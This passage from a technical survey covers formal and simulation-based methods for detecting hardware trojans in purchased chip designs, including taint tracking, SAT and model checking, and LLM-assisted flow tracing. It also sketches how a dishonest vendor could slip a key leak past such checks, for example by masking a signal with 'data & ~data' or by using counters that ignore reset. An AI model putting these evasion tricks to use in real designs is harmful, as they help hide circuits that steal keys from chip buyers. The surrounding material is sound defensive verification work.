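| RSA-T200 | Replaces the key to disable encryption | Single input | 336 s |
| RSA-T300 | Key through the ciphertext | Counter | 991 s |
| RSA-T400 | Replaces the key to leak the plaintext | Counter | 841 s |

Generating the companion circuit took at most three seconds per design. For the first four AES trojans, the output was tainted whether the trigger was on or off, because the key leaves those circuits through XOR gates, which pass on taint regardless of the other input's value.

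AES-T1700 required several steps. The core has two outputs, the ciphertext and a pin named "Antena" in the source code. With the key marked HIGH, both outputs could become HIGH. That is normal for the ciphertext, so the team used a SAT solver to try to prove that the taint on Antena was always 0. The proof failed. The solver had examined only the logic between registers, and in its counterexample the taint came from one register, SHIFTReg.

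Questa Formal, a commercial model checker, then failed to prove that SHIFTReg, the shift register that feeds the antenna pin, could never become tainted in operation. Its counterexample had the signal Tj_Trig switched on. This second counterexample led to the trojan's trigger, as the first had led to its payload, SHIFTReg.

Finally, the team simulated the circuit with the trigger on. The antenna pin switched at many moments, but its taint was 1, meaning it carried key bits, only when certain bits of a timing register had particular values. Hu and colleagues explain that the first three times this happened, the pin transmitted the three lowest bits of the key. The transitions with a taint of 0 looked similar on the pin but carried no information about the key.

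The trigger of AES-T1700 is a 128-bit counter of encryptions. At a billion encryptions per second, the counter would take about 10^22 years to fill, so the model checker must have started from, or assumed, a state in which the trigger was already on. The result shows that the core contains a circuit for leaking the key, which a buyer wants to know even though no chip would last long enough for the counter to fill.

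### Properties that require a flow

RSA-T400 replaces the key with another one, after which only the attacker can decrypt the output. An engineer could check that the key register stays LOW, but would need to know which register holds the key. Hu and colleagues instead reasoned that in a correct RSA core, every key bit influences every bit of the ciphertext. They marked individual key bits as HIGH and tried to prove that the ciphertext is always HIGH when it is valid. The model checker found a case in which valid ciphertext was LOW, so the real key had no influence on it and must have been replaced.

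The same run revealed an unintentional flaw in the core. Its encryption time depends on the key, so the signal that marks a finished ciphertext could also become HIGH.

A taint of 1 shows only that there may be an influence, while a taint of 0 proves that there is none. Proving that the ciphertext is always HIGH (a taint of 1) therefore doesn't show that the core is clean, and Hu and colleagues go too far when they write that it would guarantee that nobody can replace the key. If the proof fails, that is good evidence of a trojan, provided the chip can reach the state in which it fails.

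Still, this kind of property helps with version B of the running example, which puts the bare key on the data output. The confidentiality checks did not distinguish it from an honest block. We can mark the data as tainted instead of the key, and assert that every bit of `out` is always tainted. The honest block passes because an XOR gate always passes taint on. Version B fails because its output in the trigger cycle is the key alone. The rewritten form of version B, which feeds zeros into the XOR in place of the data, fails for the same reason. The buyer doesn't need a specification of the cipher, but must know that its output should always depend on its data.

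A dishonest vendor who expects this check can get around it:

```
assign out = fire ? (key ^ (data & ~data)) : (data ^ key);
```

The expression `data & ~data` is always zero, so the trojan still outputs the key. But both inputs of that AND gate are tainted, so by the AND rule its output is tainted too, and the assertion holds in every cycle. A synthesis tool would simplify this expression to zero before anyone adds the taint logic, so the vendor would have to write the zero in a form the tool doesn't recognise.

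The study doesn't give the properties that exposed RSA-T100 and RSA-T300, which send the key out through the ciphertext port. The requirement that each key bit affect every ciphertext bit could have exposed them, since a key bit sent out unencrypted affects only one bit of the port.

Hu and colleagues say their method doesn't cover trojans that deny service or slow the chip down, or those that leak information through power consumption, electromagnetic radiation or other physical side channels. They still caught the radio trojans in the table because the signal that drives the antenna is a wire in the netlist. They also limit the method to trojans inserted during specification or design.

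All eleven designs contain a trojan, so the run times measure how quickly the tools find a leak in a small encryption core, not how long they would take to prove that a clean core has none.

### Automating the check with Z3

In the 2016 study, people still had to choose which register to examine next. In 2020 Zhang, He and colleagues, in *A Formal Framework for Gate-Level Information Leakage Using Z3*, removed this manual step for circuits without registers. Z3 is a solver from Microsoft that handles arithmetic as well as true-or-false variables. Their program reads a netlist and writes three groups of constraints. For a single AND gate whose input b is secret, they are:

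```
circuit:    o == a & b
taint:      o_t == (a & b_t) | (b & a_t) | (a_t & b_t)
property:   a_t == 0,  b_t == 1,  o_t == 1
```

The property describes the leak, so any solution is an input that causes the leak. Here Z3 finds two solutions, both with a = 1. If there were no solution, no input could carry the taint to the output, which would prove the circuit free of leaks to that pin. The user only has to specify which inputs are secret and which outputs an attacker can see.

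The team took 22 public benchmark circuits and inserted a trojan into each. In 20 of them a specific input pattern triggers the trojan, which then passes one secret bit to the outputs. In the other two the trojan is always on. Z3 found all 22 on an ordinary desktop computer with 8 gigabytes of memory. These are some of the results:

| Circuit | Gates | Gates of taint logic | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
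| c432 | 160 | 775 | 0.2 s |
| c6288 | 2,416 | 9,364 | 1.2 s |
| log2 | 46,746 | 155,981 | 54 s |
| memctrl | 81,588 | 224,428 | 58 s |
| div | 100,985 | 274,228 | about 5 min |

The divider, `div`, has about a quarter more gates than the memory controller, `memctrl`, but took five times as long, with nearly all of that time spent on solving. In c432 the tool also traced 167 separate paths by which the secret could leave the circuit, which gives the designer places to start looking.

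Zhang and colleagues name two major limitations. The first is that the program can't translate registers, so users have to manually convert any design that contains them. It therefore can't automatically check for counter triggers like the one in the running example, and all the trojans in the experiment depend only on present inputs. The second is that proving a design clean can take far longer than finding a leak, because the solver has to exclude every possibility instead of finding one solution. The team proposes stopping the solver after a time that depends on the size of the netlist and reporting a weaker result. A buyer can't treat that result as a proof, because the solver stopped before it could rule out a leak.

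Other groups have extended GLIFT to designs with registers. According to *LLM-IFT* (2025), one group combined it with bounded model checking, which supplies a counterexample when a design violates the policy. Another used the proof assistant Coq to verify trojan conditions in an OpenRISC processor and in RSA cores. Zhang and colleagues criticize the Coq method because engineers have to construct the proofs by hand.

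### More than two labels

A single taint bit can separate secret from public data, but some policies need more levels. A military system may distinguish unclassified, confidential, secret and top secret data. A chip designer may trust the company's own blocks most, a vendor's less and open-source ones least. Such an ordering of labels is called a security lattice. Information may flow up the lattice, to a more secret label, but never down.

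Hu and colleagues' paper on lattices generalises the gate rules accordingly. Take an AND gate with one secret and one unclassified input. If both are 1, changing the secret input would change the output, so the output is secret. If both are 0, the unclassified 0 alone holds the output at 0, so the output is unclassified. In general, the output takes the higher label when both inputs are 1 and the lower label when both are 0. If the inputs differ, it takes the label of the input that is 0.

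Some labels are unordered, for example when a chip holds the secrets of two customers who must not see each other's data. Suppose both inputs of the AND gate are 0 and each belongs to a different customer. Hu and colleagues show that the output can safely carry either customer's label, and let the designer pick one. Labeling it "unclassified", the highest label below both, would be wrong because changing both inputs together would change the output.

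They tested a four-level lattice on RSA-T400, the design in which the later study found a key replacement and a timing leak. They divided the 32-bit key into four bytes and labelled them from top secret for the highest byte down to unclassified for the lowest. In simulation, the label of the ready pin changed from unclassified to confidential and finally to top secret, while the pin stayed at 0 until the encryption finished. The key therefore affected when the pin went to 1, but not whether it did. The order of the labels also showed that the core processes the key from the lowest bits to the highest, which a one-bit taint on the whole key would not have revealed.

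Tracking more security levels takes more logic. Across 15 benchmark designs, the circuit and its tracking logic together were on average 2.7 times as large with three levels as with two, and 3.5 times as large with four. When two of the four levels were not ordered relative to each other, they were 3.9 times as large.

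## Precision and cost of flow tracking on larger designs

The Trust-Hub encryption cores are small enough for a solver to handle the full gate-level tracking logic in a few minutes. For a modern processor, the tracking logic can be several times as large as the processor itself. Engineers can shrink it with simpler taint rules, but these cause more false alarms, and someone has to investigate each one.

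### What makes a taint precise

Fan and colleagues define precision with the same two-run comparison that defines noninterference. Take a block with public inputs p, secret inputs s and output y = f(p, s), and consider one particular run:

```
exact taint of y = 1   if some s' gives f(p, s') != f(p, s)
                 = 0   otherwise
```

A taint rule is precise if it always produces the exact taint. A sound but imprecise rule may produce 1 where the exact taint is 0, but never the reverse.

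The coarse rule that GLIFT replaced, `a_t | b_t` for an AND gate, is sound but imprecise because it taints the output even when a public 0 on one input blocks a secret on the other. Applied to whole words, it taints all eight bits of `secret & 8'h0F`, although the expression keeps only the lower four bits of the 8-bit secret and sets the rest to zero.

GLIFT's rule for AND gets both cases right. But precise gates can still raise false alarms in combination, as they did in the multiplexer built from gates. Fan and colleagues give another example:

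```
a = c & d;
b = ~c & d;
y = a & b;
```

The signal a is 1 only when c is 1, and b is 1 only when c is 0, so y is always 0. Now suppose c is secret and d is a public 1. Changing c changes both a and b, so both are correctly tainted. The AND rule then taints y because two tainted inputs could both become 1, which never happens in this circuit. Such false taint can arise wherever a signal splits and its branches meet again, which engineers call reconvergence. A dishonest vendor can also use reconvergence on purpose, as with the expression `data & ~data` that defeated the check on version B.

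A single exact rule for the whole circuit would avoid the problem, but it is hard to compute. Suppose all of a circuit's inputs are secret and its output is currently 0. The exact taint is 1 if some other input would make the output 1, and deciding whether such an input exists is the problem that SAT solvers work on. The survey by Hu and colleagues reports a proof that generating precise tracking logic is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every circuit. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026) write in *Compass* that exact logic would have to grow exponentially with the size of the circuit. All practical tools therefore allow some false alarms.

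A false alarm can help find a trojan. In version A of the running example, the precise rule leaves the ready pin untainted until the trigger fires, whereas the coarse rule taints it in the first cycle. This is a false alarm by the definition above, because a different key would not change the pin in that cycle, but it points to the trojan. Hu and colleagues also observe that imprecise tracking can help identify leaks that occur only under rare conditions.

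If every gate uses the coarse rule, taint spreads along every wire regardless of the values it carries. Any pin still clean when the spreading stops has no path from the key, which proves that the key can never reach it. But the coarse rule also reports paths that the designers included and then disabled. Hu and colleagues give the example of a disabled debug port with access to critical memory.

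### From gates to operators and cells

Designers write additions, multiplications and if-statements, which synthesis breaks into gates, creating reconverging paths that were not in the source code. *Register Transfer Level Information Flow Tracking for Provably Secure Hardware Design* (Ardeshiricham, Hu and colleagues, 2017) therefore attaches the taint rules to the operators in the source. Its tool, RTLIFT, reads Verilog, replaces each operator with a library module that computes both the result and its taint, and writes out ordinary Verilog. A multiplexer gets a single rule, which removes the false alarm that arises when it is built from four gates.

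Tests on about a million random inputs compared gate-level flow tracking with RTLIFT, which works at the register-transfer level. Gate-level rules tainted the output of a 16-way case statement in 95 percent of the tests, and RTLIFT did so in 83 percent. For a 16-bit multiplier, the number of tainted output bits differed by about 1 percent, but RTLIFT's tracking logic took up little more than a quarter of the area of the gate-level tracking logic.

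Verification was also faster with RTLIFT. The model checker Questa Formal took 2 minutes 38 seconds to establish that the key of a 32-bit RSA core flows to the ciphertext, compared with just over 10 minutes at gate level. On a 128-bit core, the same check took under 10 minutes, while the gate-level version reached the one-hour time limit. Four of the Trust-Hub AES trojans each took a little over a minute to check, compared with nearly seven minutes at gate level. Those gate-level times come from the 2016 trojan study, so part of the difference may be due to a different computer.

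All of these runs found a flow. Ardeshiricham and colleagues also proved the absence of one, on a bus shared by several devices, where they wanted to show that one device's requests never affect when another gets access. When the bus gave each device a fixed time slot, the coarse rules were enough for the proof. They then divided the devices into two groups, with time slots for the groups and turn-taking within each. The coarse rules now indicated a flow between the groups, but the precise rules were enough to prove that there was none. Ardeshiricham and colleagues suggest starting with the coarse rules, which take less computation, and using the precise ones only if the coarse ones indicate a flow.

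*CellIFT* (Solt, Gras and Razavi, 2022) tracks information flow at a level between source code and gates. Synthesis tools first translate a design into cells, which are operations on whole words such as adders, comparators and multiplexers. The number of cell types is limited, so a library with one rule for each can cover any design. Each data bit still has its own taint bit.

CellIFT was applied to five designs based on the open RISC-V instruction set, one of them a complete system-on-chip. The existing gate-level tool failed on two of the five. In simulation, CellIFT was 21 to 61 times faster than that tool, without losing precision. It also detected the leaks behind Meltdown and Spectre, two classes of processor vulnerability.

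Even so, the overhead is high on a large processor. Fan and colleagues measured CellIFT on Mega-BOOM, the largest configuration of the open-source processor BOOM, which has about 136,000 cells. The tracking logic increased the design to 5.81 times its original size and made simulation 143.72 times slower, so a set of tests that normally takes an hour would take six days. *HybriDIFT* found that tracking large memories with existing methods also adds high overhead, and argues that precise tracking of implicit flows inside them seems useless.

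### When taint reaches the control logic

A processor's control signals determine what hundreds of registers do next, so one tainted signal can taint all of those registers. *DejaVuzz* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used CellIFT's rules and traced such a case in BOOM's reorder buffer, which lists the instructions in progress. Processors predict which way a branch will go and start executing instructions early. If the prediction is wrong, the reorder buffer cancels those instructions by moving a pointer back to an earlier entry.

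In the example, some instructions have used secret data, and they taint the buffer's state when they finish. The rollback then taints the pointer, which taints the signal that admits new instructions. Each register in the buffer has a multiplexer that either keeps the old value or loads a new one, and both tainted signals help control it. By the multiplexer rule, a tainted select line taints the output whenever the two data inputs differ. All 736 registers that hold the buffer's entries become tainted at once, and the engineer can no longer tell where the secret went.

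Xu and colleagues reduced this over-tainting by comparing runs with different secrets. A control signal passes on its taint only if its value differs between the runs. Their tool found five previously unknown vulnerabilities in BOOM and XiangShan. However, the method is not sound, because the runs cover only the secrets tried. A control signal that reacts to just one particular key would almost certainly look harmless.

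### Compass: start coarse and refine

Most of a processor doesn't need precise tracking. If a defence keeps secrets out of the branch predictor, for example, a single taint bit for the whole predictor is enough, because it will stay at 0. But it is hard to know where precision is needed. Yang and colleagues note that the processor Rocket has about 193,000 gates, and choosing one of three possible rules for each gives 3^193,000 combinations.

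Their tool, Compass, uses counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), an established model-checking technique, to find a workable combination. It starts with one taint bit per module and the coarse rule everywhere. A model checker then searches for a run in which taint reaches the output an attacker can see.

When the model checker finds a run that raises an alarm, Compass tests whether the alarm is real. It makes two copies of the original design and fixes the first to the values from that run. In the second copy, the public inputs are the same but the solver can choose a different secret. If no secret makes the outputs differ within the length of the run, the alarm is false.

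Compass then follows the false taint backwards from the output. At each gate, it looks for a falsely tainted input whose value could affect the gate's output, then continues from that input. When it reaches a gate with no such input, that gate's rule must have introduced the false taint. An engineer replaces the rule with a finer one, first trying rules that use more of the signals' values, then smaller groups of bits per taint bit, and finally a custom rule for the module. The loop repeats until the model checker finds a real leak, proves there is none, or runs out of time.

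Running the solver on every gate would be slow, so during the backward search Compass flips all the secret's bits in a simulation and checks whether the signal changes. This check can misclassify a real taint as a false one. The error leads to an unnecessary refinement but can't make Compass miss a leak, because every replacement rule is also sound.

On Rocket, the process took 15 false alarms and 74 refinements. The resulting logic uses one taint bit for all 2,015 register bits of an address-translation buffer. The tracking logic increased the gate count by an average of 46 percent across four processors, compared with 293 percent for CellIFT. Simulation overhead fell less, from 351 to 205 percent on the three processors simulated.

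Model checking benefited more. The property was that secrets must not leak through instructions that the processor executes early and then cancels. The table gives the time for a complete proof or, if the tool stopped before completing one, the number of cycles it had checked. The times for Compass include refinement.

| Processor | Two-copy check | CellIFT | Compass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sodor | proof in 23 hours | proof in 1.6 hours | proof in 5.2 minutes |
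| Rocket | 19 cycles in 7 days | 41 cycles in 7 days | 159 cycles in 25 hours |
| BOOM-S | 22 cycles in 7 days | 26 cycles in 7 days | 28 cycles in 55 hours |
| ProSpeCT-S | 29 cycles in 7 days | 29 cycles in 7 days | 29 cycles in 59 hours |

Only Sodor, a simple processor with a two-stage pipeline, has a complete proof. The other results cover only the first few dozen cycles after reset, or 159 at most, and a trojan with even an 8-bit counter could trigger later than that. Yang and colleagues also reduced the caches to 64 bytes each to keep the problem manageable.

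### CEGAR-T: automatic refinement for simulation

In Compass, an engineer chooses each new rule. Fan and colleagues automated that choice in CEGAR-T, which works with simulation. CEGAR-T uses one taint bit per word and starts with the coarse rule for every cell.

The tool runs random tests until taint reaches the output. It then repeats the test with CellIFT's more precise rules, and if the output is no longer tainted, the alarm was false. If the output is still tainted, a SAT solver looks for a different secret value that changes the output. This check also detects false alarms caused by reconvergence, though CEGAR-T can't remove their cause. A Princeton senior thesis, *Advancing Hardware Information Flow Tracking* (2026), addresses that problem with a similar refinement loop.

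After a false alarm, CEGAR-T lists the cells that are tainted under the current rules but not under the precise ones. It then uses a Max-SAT solver, which optimizes a choice under logical constraints, to refine as few of these cells as possible while still clearing the false taint from the output. Solving for the whole test at once gives the smallest set but timed out after 12 hours on the three largest processors. The practical version goes through the test one cycle at a time and clears false taints from the registers before they spread to the next cycle.

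Each refinement is as small as possible. Suppose an AND cell with the rule `a_t | b_t` produces a false taint when only a is tainted. CEGAR-T changes the rule to `b_t | (a_t & b)`, so the taint of a passes only when b is 1. The rule stays coarse for the case where only b is tainted until a false alarm requires changing it. Once false alarms are rare, the tool freezes the rules and runs a much larger set of tests in a faster simulator.

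Fan and colleagues tried this on six RISC-V processor designs, from the small Ibex to Mega-BOOM. The figures below are geometric means relative to the original designs:

| Tracking logic | Size (cells) | Simulation time |
|---|---|---|
| CellIFT, one taint bit per data bit | 5.64× | 34.65× |
| CellIFT, one taint bit per word | 4.99× | 6.16× |
| Coarse rules without refinement | not reported | 67.17× |
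| CEGAR-T, one cycle at a time | 1.42× | 1.79× |

Much of the speed-up over CellIFT comes from using one taint bit per word, which alone reduces the slowdown from about 35 times to about 6. The coarse rules were the slowest because the tool spent over 70 percent of the time checking false alarms. On Mega-BOOM, CEGAR-T needed to refine only 751 cells, about half a percent of the total. In 200,000 further tests per processor, it raised at most two false alarms.

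Each of the 200,000 tests executed 50 random instructions and checked whether secret data in the registers affected the time at which instructions finished. None found a leak. Because the rules are sound, the secret data did not affect the timing in any of those runs. The tests do not prove that no flows exist, since other instruction sequences could still leak.

Neither Compass nor CEGAR-T has a published test on hardware trojans, and refinement could make a dormant one harder to find. If CEGAR-T were applied to version A of the running example, the coarse rule would taint the ready pin in the first test and raise an alarm. The tool would check the alarm, find that no other key changes the pin in that cycle, and classify the alarm as false. It would then refine the multiplexer's rule, which would remove the only early sign of the trojan, and no further alarm would occur until the counter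 reached all ones.

An engineer looking for trojans should therefore keep the list of refined cells and read it. At each of these cells, only the value of some signal stopped the taint from going further, as `fire` does in version A. Most entries will be ordinary multiplexers, but a list of 751 is short enough to inspect. Compass would also classify the first alarm as false, but its model checker couldn't then prove the property for all cycles, because the leak is real.

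### OpenTitan and the commercial tool Radix

Chip companies can buy flow-tracking tools. The best-documented use of one is on OpenTitan, an open-source design for a root of trust, the part of a chip that the rest of its security depends on. In *Security Verification of the OpenTitan Hardware Root of Trust*, Meza, Restuccia and colleagues (2023) wrote down which data needed protection and from whom, turned these requirements into flow properties, and checked them with Radix, a commercial tool from Cycuity.

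According to a summary by the IEEE Computer Society, the study applied six steps to the controller for OpenTitan's one-time-programmable memory and found a potential leak. The researchers reported it with a proposed fix, and the OpenTitan team issued a patch. In a joint statement in *Security verification of an open source hardware root of trust*, Rizzo, for OpenTitan, and Oberg, for Cycuity, add that Radix led to improvements in selected blocks that conventional functional verification can miss. Both also co-wrote the study, so this is not an independent evaluation of the tool. The weakness was an accidental mistake in a public design, and nobody had tried to hide it.

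Fan and colleagues cite the study and Radix as industrial examples of testing with flow tracking in simulation. In simulation, Radix can miss a trojan that the tests never trigger.

When Cycuity was still called Tortuga Logic, it used Radix to verify the rules for access to keys in a commercial root of trust, the CryptoManager RT-600 (*Security Anchored in Hardware*, Electronic Design, 2021). Arteris completed its purchase of Cycuity in January 2026, according to *Arteris Completes Cycuity Acquisition To Add Silicon Hardware Security Assurance* (Chowdhry, 2026). Arteris also sells IP cores for the networks that connect the blocks on a chip, so a customer who checks one of those cores with Radix relies on the same company for the core and the tool. Other chip makers have also adopted the approach. Kumar and Maitra, two engineers at Marvell, describe a process that combines automatic checks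 of the source code with dynamic flow tracking.

### Asking a language model to trace the flow

*LLM-IFT* replaces taint logic with a large language model that reads the source code. A conventional program first extracts the design's modules and orders them by dependency. The model then examines one module at a time, with its earlier findings as context, and reports where sensitive data enter, what happens to them and where they go. In a final query, the model assesses whether the separate flows combine into a leak and, if so, along which path.

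The researchers tested the method on 14 Trust-Hub designs that leak information, 14 without a leak, and five OpenTitan modules, three of which contained deliberately inserted bugs. They report a success rate of 100 percent and no false alarms with GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3. Qwen Plus and Llama 3.3 each had a success rate of 81.25 percent, with false-alarm rates of 25 and 37.5 percent respectively. These false-alarm rates come from only 16 designs, eight of them free of leaks, so 25 percent means two designs. If the success rates refer to the same 16, Qwen Plus also missed one real leak.

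Dividing the design into modules was essential. When GPT-4o received the design undivided, its success rate was about 64 percent, and it missed leaks that passed through several modules.

A perfect score on these designs doesn't make the method sound. GLIFT's soundness is argued gate by gate, so it holds for every circuit made of those gates. The language model applies no fixed rule that anyone could prove correct, and no other program checks its answer, so it may miss a flow in the next design even if it found every flow in the last one. The Trust-Hub designs are also public and often discussed, and their signals have names like "Tj_Trig", so the model may recognise a trojan without tracing anything. A real attacker would choose innocent names and could add comments that explain away the extra circuit, neither of which affects taint logic. The method can still help find leaks, because an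 engineer can confirm a reported path by simulating it, but when the model reports no leak, there is no path to simulate.

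## Checking trojan properties with model checkers

A model checker takes a design and a property and either proves the property or returns a run that violates it. The strength of a proof depends on how many clock cycles it covers and which states the tool started from.

### Unrolling the design

Bounded model checking asks whether a property can fail within k clock cycles of a reset. The tool unrolls the design into one copy of its logic per cycle and writes the question as one formula for a SAT solver:

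```
I(s0) & T(s0,s1) & T(s1,s2) & ... & T(s(k-1),sk)
      & ( !P(s0) | !P(s1) | ... | !P(sk) )
```

The states s0 to sk are the contents of all the registers in successive cycles. I(s0) requires the first state to be the reset state, T(s, s') requires that some input takes the design from s to s' in one cycle, and P is the property. The second line requires P to fail in at least one cycle. Any solution is a run from reset to a violation, including the inputs that cause it. If there is no solution, P holds for k cycles, and the engineer can try a larger k.

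For version A of the running example, let P be "the taint of `ready` is 0". That taint equals `fire`, so P fails exactly when the counter is all ones. The counter is k in sk, so the formula has no solution until k reaches 4,294,967,295. A proof to depth 100 succeeds for both version A and the block without a trojan, so it doesn't distinguish them.

### Induction and unreachable states

Induction can prove a property for every cycle with only two short queries:

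```
base:   I(s)             implies  P(s)
step:   P(s) & T(s, s')  implies  P(s')
```

The base case is that the property P holds after reset. The inductive step is that if P holds in any state, it also holds in the next. The step's starting state is symbolic, because the solver may choose any state s that satisfies P.

For version A, the base case succeeds but the inductive step fails. The solver starts from the state in which the counter is one below all ones, and in the next cycle the key bit reaches the pin. It finds this counterexample immediately, however long the counter is.

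But the solver may also pick a state that the chip can never enter. Suppose an honest design has a 4-bit counter that runs from 0 to 9 and starts again, and a leftover test feature that needs the value 12:

```
if (reset || count == 9)  count <= 0;
else                      count <= count + 1;

assign ready = (count == 12) ? key[0] : done;
```

The key never reaches the pin, yet the step fails because the solver can start with the counter at 11. To remove the false alarm, the engineer adds an invariant (a statement that is true in every reachable state), in this case `count <= 9`. It holds after reset, and each transition preserves it because 9 is followed by 0. It also rules out 12, so the proof succeeds.

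Finding such invariants is much of the work of checking a real block. *Ensuring Trust Of Third-Party Hardware Design With Constrained Sequential Equivalence Checking*, a Virginia Tech thesis, uses them to exclude large numbers of unreachable states when checking purchased cores. The tool must also prove each invariant, because an engineer who assumed without proof that the counter in version A never reaches all ones would get a successful proof for a design that contains a trojan.

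### Registers that may change only in listed ways

Many trojans work by corrupting an important register, such as the key register of a cipher or the program counter of a processor. The buyer can list the legitimate ways to change the register and require that it otherwise keeps its value. For a key register, the property might be:

```
assert property (@(posedge clk)
  !reset && !write_enable |=> $stable(key_reg));
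```

A model checker can test whether a register changes only in permitted ways. For a key register, the property requires that the value stay the same in the next cycle unless there is a reset or a write in the current one. Vedula, Rajendran and colleagues describe this method in *System, method and computer-accessible medium for security verification* (2018), a patent that New York University applied for in 2015. They took the permitted changes from the chips' datasheets. The program counter of a small processor, for example, may go to zero on reset, advance by one, or load a new address on a jump, a return or an interrupt. Leaving a permitted change off the list causes false alarms, while adding one that the datasheet doesn't allow can hide a trojan.

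The team checked nine Trust-Hub designs with both a bounded model checker from Cadence and a test generator from Synopsys. A test generator normally looks for inputs that expose manufacturing defects, such as a wire stuck at 1. Exposing that defect takes an input that would drive the wire to 0 in a working chip. The team therefore added a monitor circuit whose output is 1 as long as the property holds, and had the generator look for a test for "stuck at 1" on that output. Any such test would drive the output to 0 in a working chip, so it is an input that violates the property.

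The table gives the time to find each trojan, followed by the largest number of cycles the tool could unroll in about 60 seconds.

| Design | What the trojan does | Model checker | Test generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC8051-T400 | Blocks interrupts | 0.01 s, 140 cycles | 0.001 s, 480 cycles |
| MC8051-T700 | Sets data to zero | 0.01 s, 160 cycles | 0.001 s, 450 cycles |
| MC8051-T800 | Lowers the stack pointer by two | 0.01 s, 160 cycles | 0.001 s, 430 cycles |
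| RISC-T100 | Advances the program counter by two | 23.9 s, 50 cycles | 8.6 s, 160 cycles |
| RISC-T300 | Changes data written to memory | 75.6 s, 60 cycles | 0.56 s, 160 cycles |
| RISC-T400 | Sets a memory address to zero | 74.7 s, 60 cycles | 0.58 s, 160 cycles |
| AES-T700 | Changes eight key bits | 40.6 s, 50 cycles | 0.22 s, 150 cycles |
| AES-T800 | Changes the key register | 40.6 s, 70 cycles | 0.41 s, 160 cycles |
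| AES-T1200 | Changes the key register | not found | not found |

AES-T1200's trigger depends on a 128-bit counter, so neither tool could reach it. The three RISC results are hard to explain because those trojans trigger only after 100 instructions of a certain kind, each taking four cycles, but the model checker unrolled only 50 or 60 cycles. Perhaps the counters in those runs didn't start at zero. Neither tool raised an alarm on clean versions of the three host designs.

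A vendor who knows which register the buyer will check can leave it intact and make the circuit use a different one. Vedula and colleagues add two properties to catch this. With the first, they search all pairs of registers for hidden copies of the important register and then check the copies as well. The second requires that the output always depends on the important register, so the circuit can't bypass it. They detected both hidden copies and bypasses in modified versions of the same designs, except for the version of AES-T1200 that bypasses the key register. They missed it because it switches to another register only after about 2^128 cycles.

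For triggers beyond the depth they could check, they suggest resetting the chip every few hundred cycles, which they estimate would reduce its throughput by less than 1 percent. This would work on version A, whose counter returns to zero on reset. Nahiyan and colleagues object that a trojan can keep its count in flip-flops that have no reset input, which are available in standard cell libraries. They used such flip-flops for the 20-bit counter they added to the AES-T1100 trigger.

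Such a register can hold any value after a reset, so a careful engineer leaves its starting value unconstrained. The solver can then start the counter at its trigger value, so the delay no longer hides the trojan.

### Secrets that must not reach an output

Rajendran, Dhandayuthapany and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Security Verification of Third Party Intellectual Property Cores for Information Leakage*, turned from corrupted registers to leaked secrets. The patent gives the details. The tool makes two copies of the design, fixes one secret bit at 0 in the first and at 1 in the second, and connects all other inputs together. For key bit 0 of the toy block:

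```
block one (clk, reset, data, {key[7:1], 1'b0}, ready1, out1);
block two (clk, reset, data, {key[7:1], 1'b1}, ready2, out2);

assert property (@(posedge clk) !(ready1 == 0 && ready2 == 1));
```

The assertion fails if the pin ever follows the key bit, and a second assertion covers the pin showing the opposite of the bit. Together they require `ready1 == ready2` for any two keys that differ only in bit 0. Repeating the check for every key bit proves noninterference, because flipping one bit at a time can turn any key into any other.

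The team reports finding all 12 trojans it tested, ten in AES and two in RSA. Finding the first leaked bit took about 95 seconds and 4 gigabytes of memory in each AES design, and under three seconds in RSA. The tool could unroll the AES designs for 740 to 7,605 cycles, but the RSA designs for only 160 and 220.

A 128-bit counter triggers two of the AES trojans, AES-T900 and AES-T1200, so no model checker could have reached their triggers from reset. The tool found them because their leak circuits connect the key to the output even before the trigger. In AES-T900, an XOR gate combines the key with a register that should hold a random-looking value. The tool started every uninitialised register at zero, and XOR with zero passes the key bit through unchanged. The tool found only about half of the inverted connections in that design, because the rest depended on the counter. These two results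 show that the tool can find a leak circuit that is always connected, but not that it can find a trigger that far from reset.

Nahiyan and colleagues argue that this kind of property produces many false alarms. They tested it on C17, a tiny benchmark circuit, with an input and an output that have no path between them:

```
never ( (N1 == N23) or (not N1 == N23) )
```

A Cadence tool reported a violation, but this assertion fails for any pair of wires in any circuit, because two bits are always either equal or opposite. The two-copy form in the patent avoids this fault because an output with no path from the secret is the same in both copies.

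It raises false alarms at the ciphertext port, where even a correct cipher's output depends on the key. The patent reports no tests of the leak property on clean designs.

### Letting a test generator set the registers

Nahiyan and colleagues use a test generator in a way that avoids the depth problem. Chips usually contain scan chains, which link the flip-flops so that a test machine can load and read them directly. In the analysis, a scan flip-flop can take any value, like a register in a symbolic starting state.

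To follow a key bit, the method assumes that the wire carrying it is stuck at 0, then that it is stuck at 1. If the generator finds tests that expose both faults at some register, the key bit can influence that register. The procedure works outwards from the key:

1. Give every flip-flop scan, and find the first registers that the key bit can reach.
2. Remove scan from those registers, so that the key bit can pass through them.
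3. Look for the next registers it reaches, and repeat until it arrives at the chip's outputs or the generator finds no more tests.

The method lists every place where the generator could observe the key bit. To separate legitimate places from malicious ones, it also lists all the logic that feeds the ciphertext port. A register that receives the key but doesn't feed that port is suspicious. This check catches leak circuits separate from the cipher, including AES-T2000 and AES-T2100, which send the key to an internal register and leak it through power consumption. JasperGold, a commercial tool from Cadence, missed both when the team used it to check for flows from the key to the output ports.

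For trojans that leak the key through the ciphertext port itself, the method compares path lengths. A key bit passes through many gates in a real cipher, but only a few if a trojan sends it straight to the port.

The team found all 18 trojans it tried, 12 that leak information and six that tamper with registers. Checking one key bit took 240 to 365 seconds in AES, about 20 seconds in RSA, 80 in DES and 1.5 in PRESENT, a small cipher. Finding each tampering trojan took 0.4 to 212 seconds. AES-T1100 took 362.9 seconds in its original form and 364.5 with the added 20-bit counter that had defeated bounded model checking.

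Version A would be just as easy, because the generator can load all ones into the counter. It may also report leaks that can't happen, as with any symbolic starting state. All 18 designs contain a trojan, so the experiment doesn't measure the rate of false alarms.

A clean result is weaker than a proof. A test generator may stop before finishing a hard search, and the team notes that the list may then omit some places the key can reach. The generator also can't set latches or certain flip-flops, but the tool warns about these. The path-length test relies on an engineer's judgement of what is too short. In the toy block, where the legitimate path is a single XOR gate, the test wouldn't distinguish version B from a block without a trojan.

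### Comparing with a golden model

If the buyer has a golden model, they don't need to list properties one by one, because any difference in behaviour is a violation. Equivalence-checking tools usually pair the registers of the two designs and assume that each pair holds equal values. They then check that the logic gives equal outputs and equal next values. This is a proof by induction whose invariant is that the paired registers are equal, so the computation it needs doesn't depend on how many clock cycles pass before a trigger fires. The extra counter in version A has no partner in a clean block, so the solver can set it to all ones, and the ready pins then differ.

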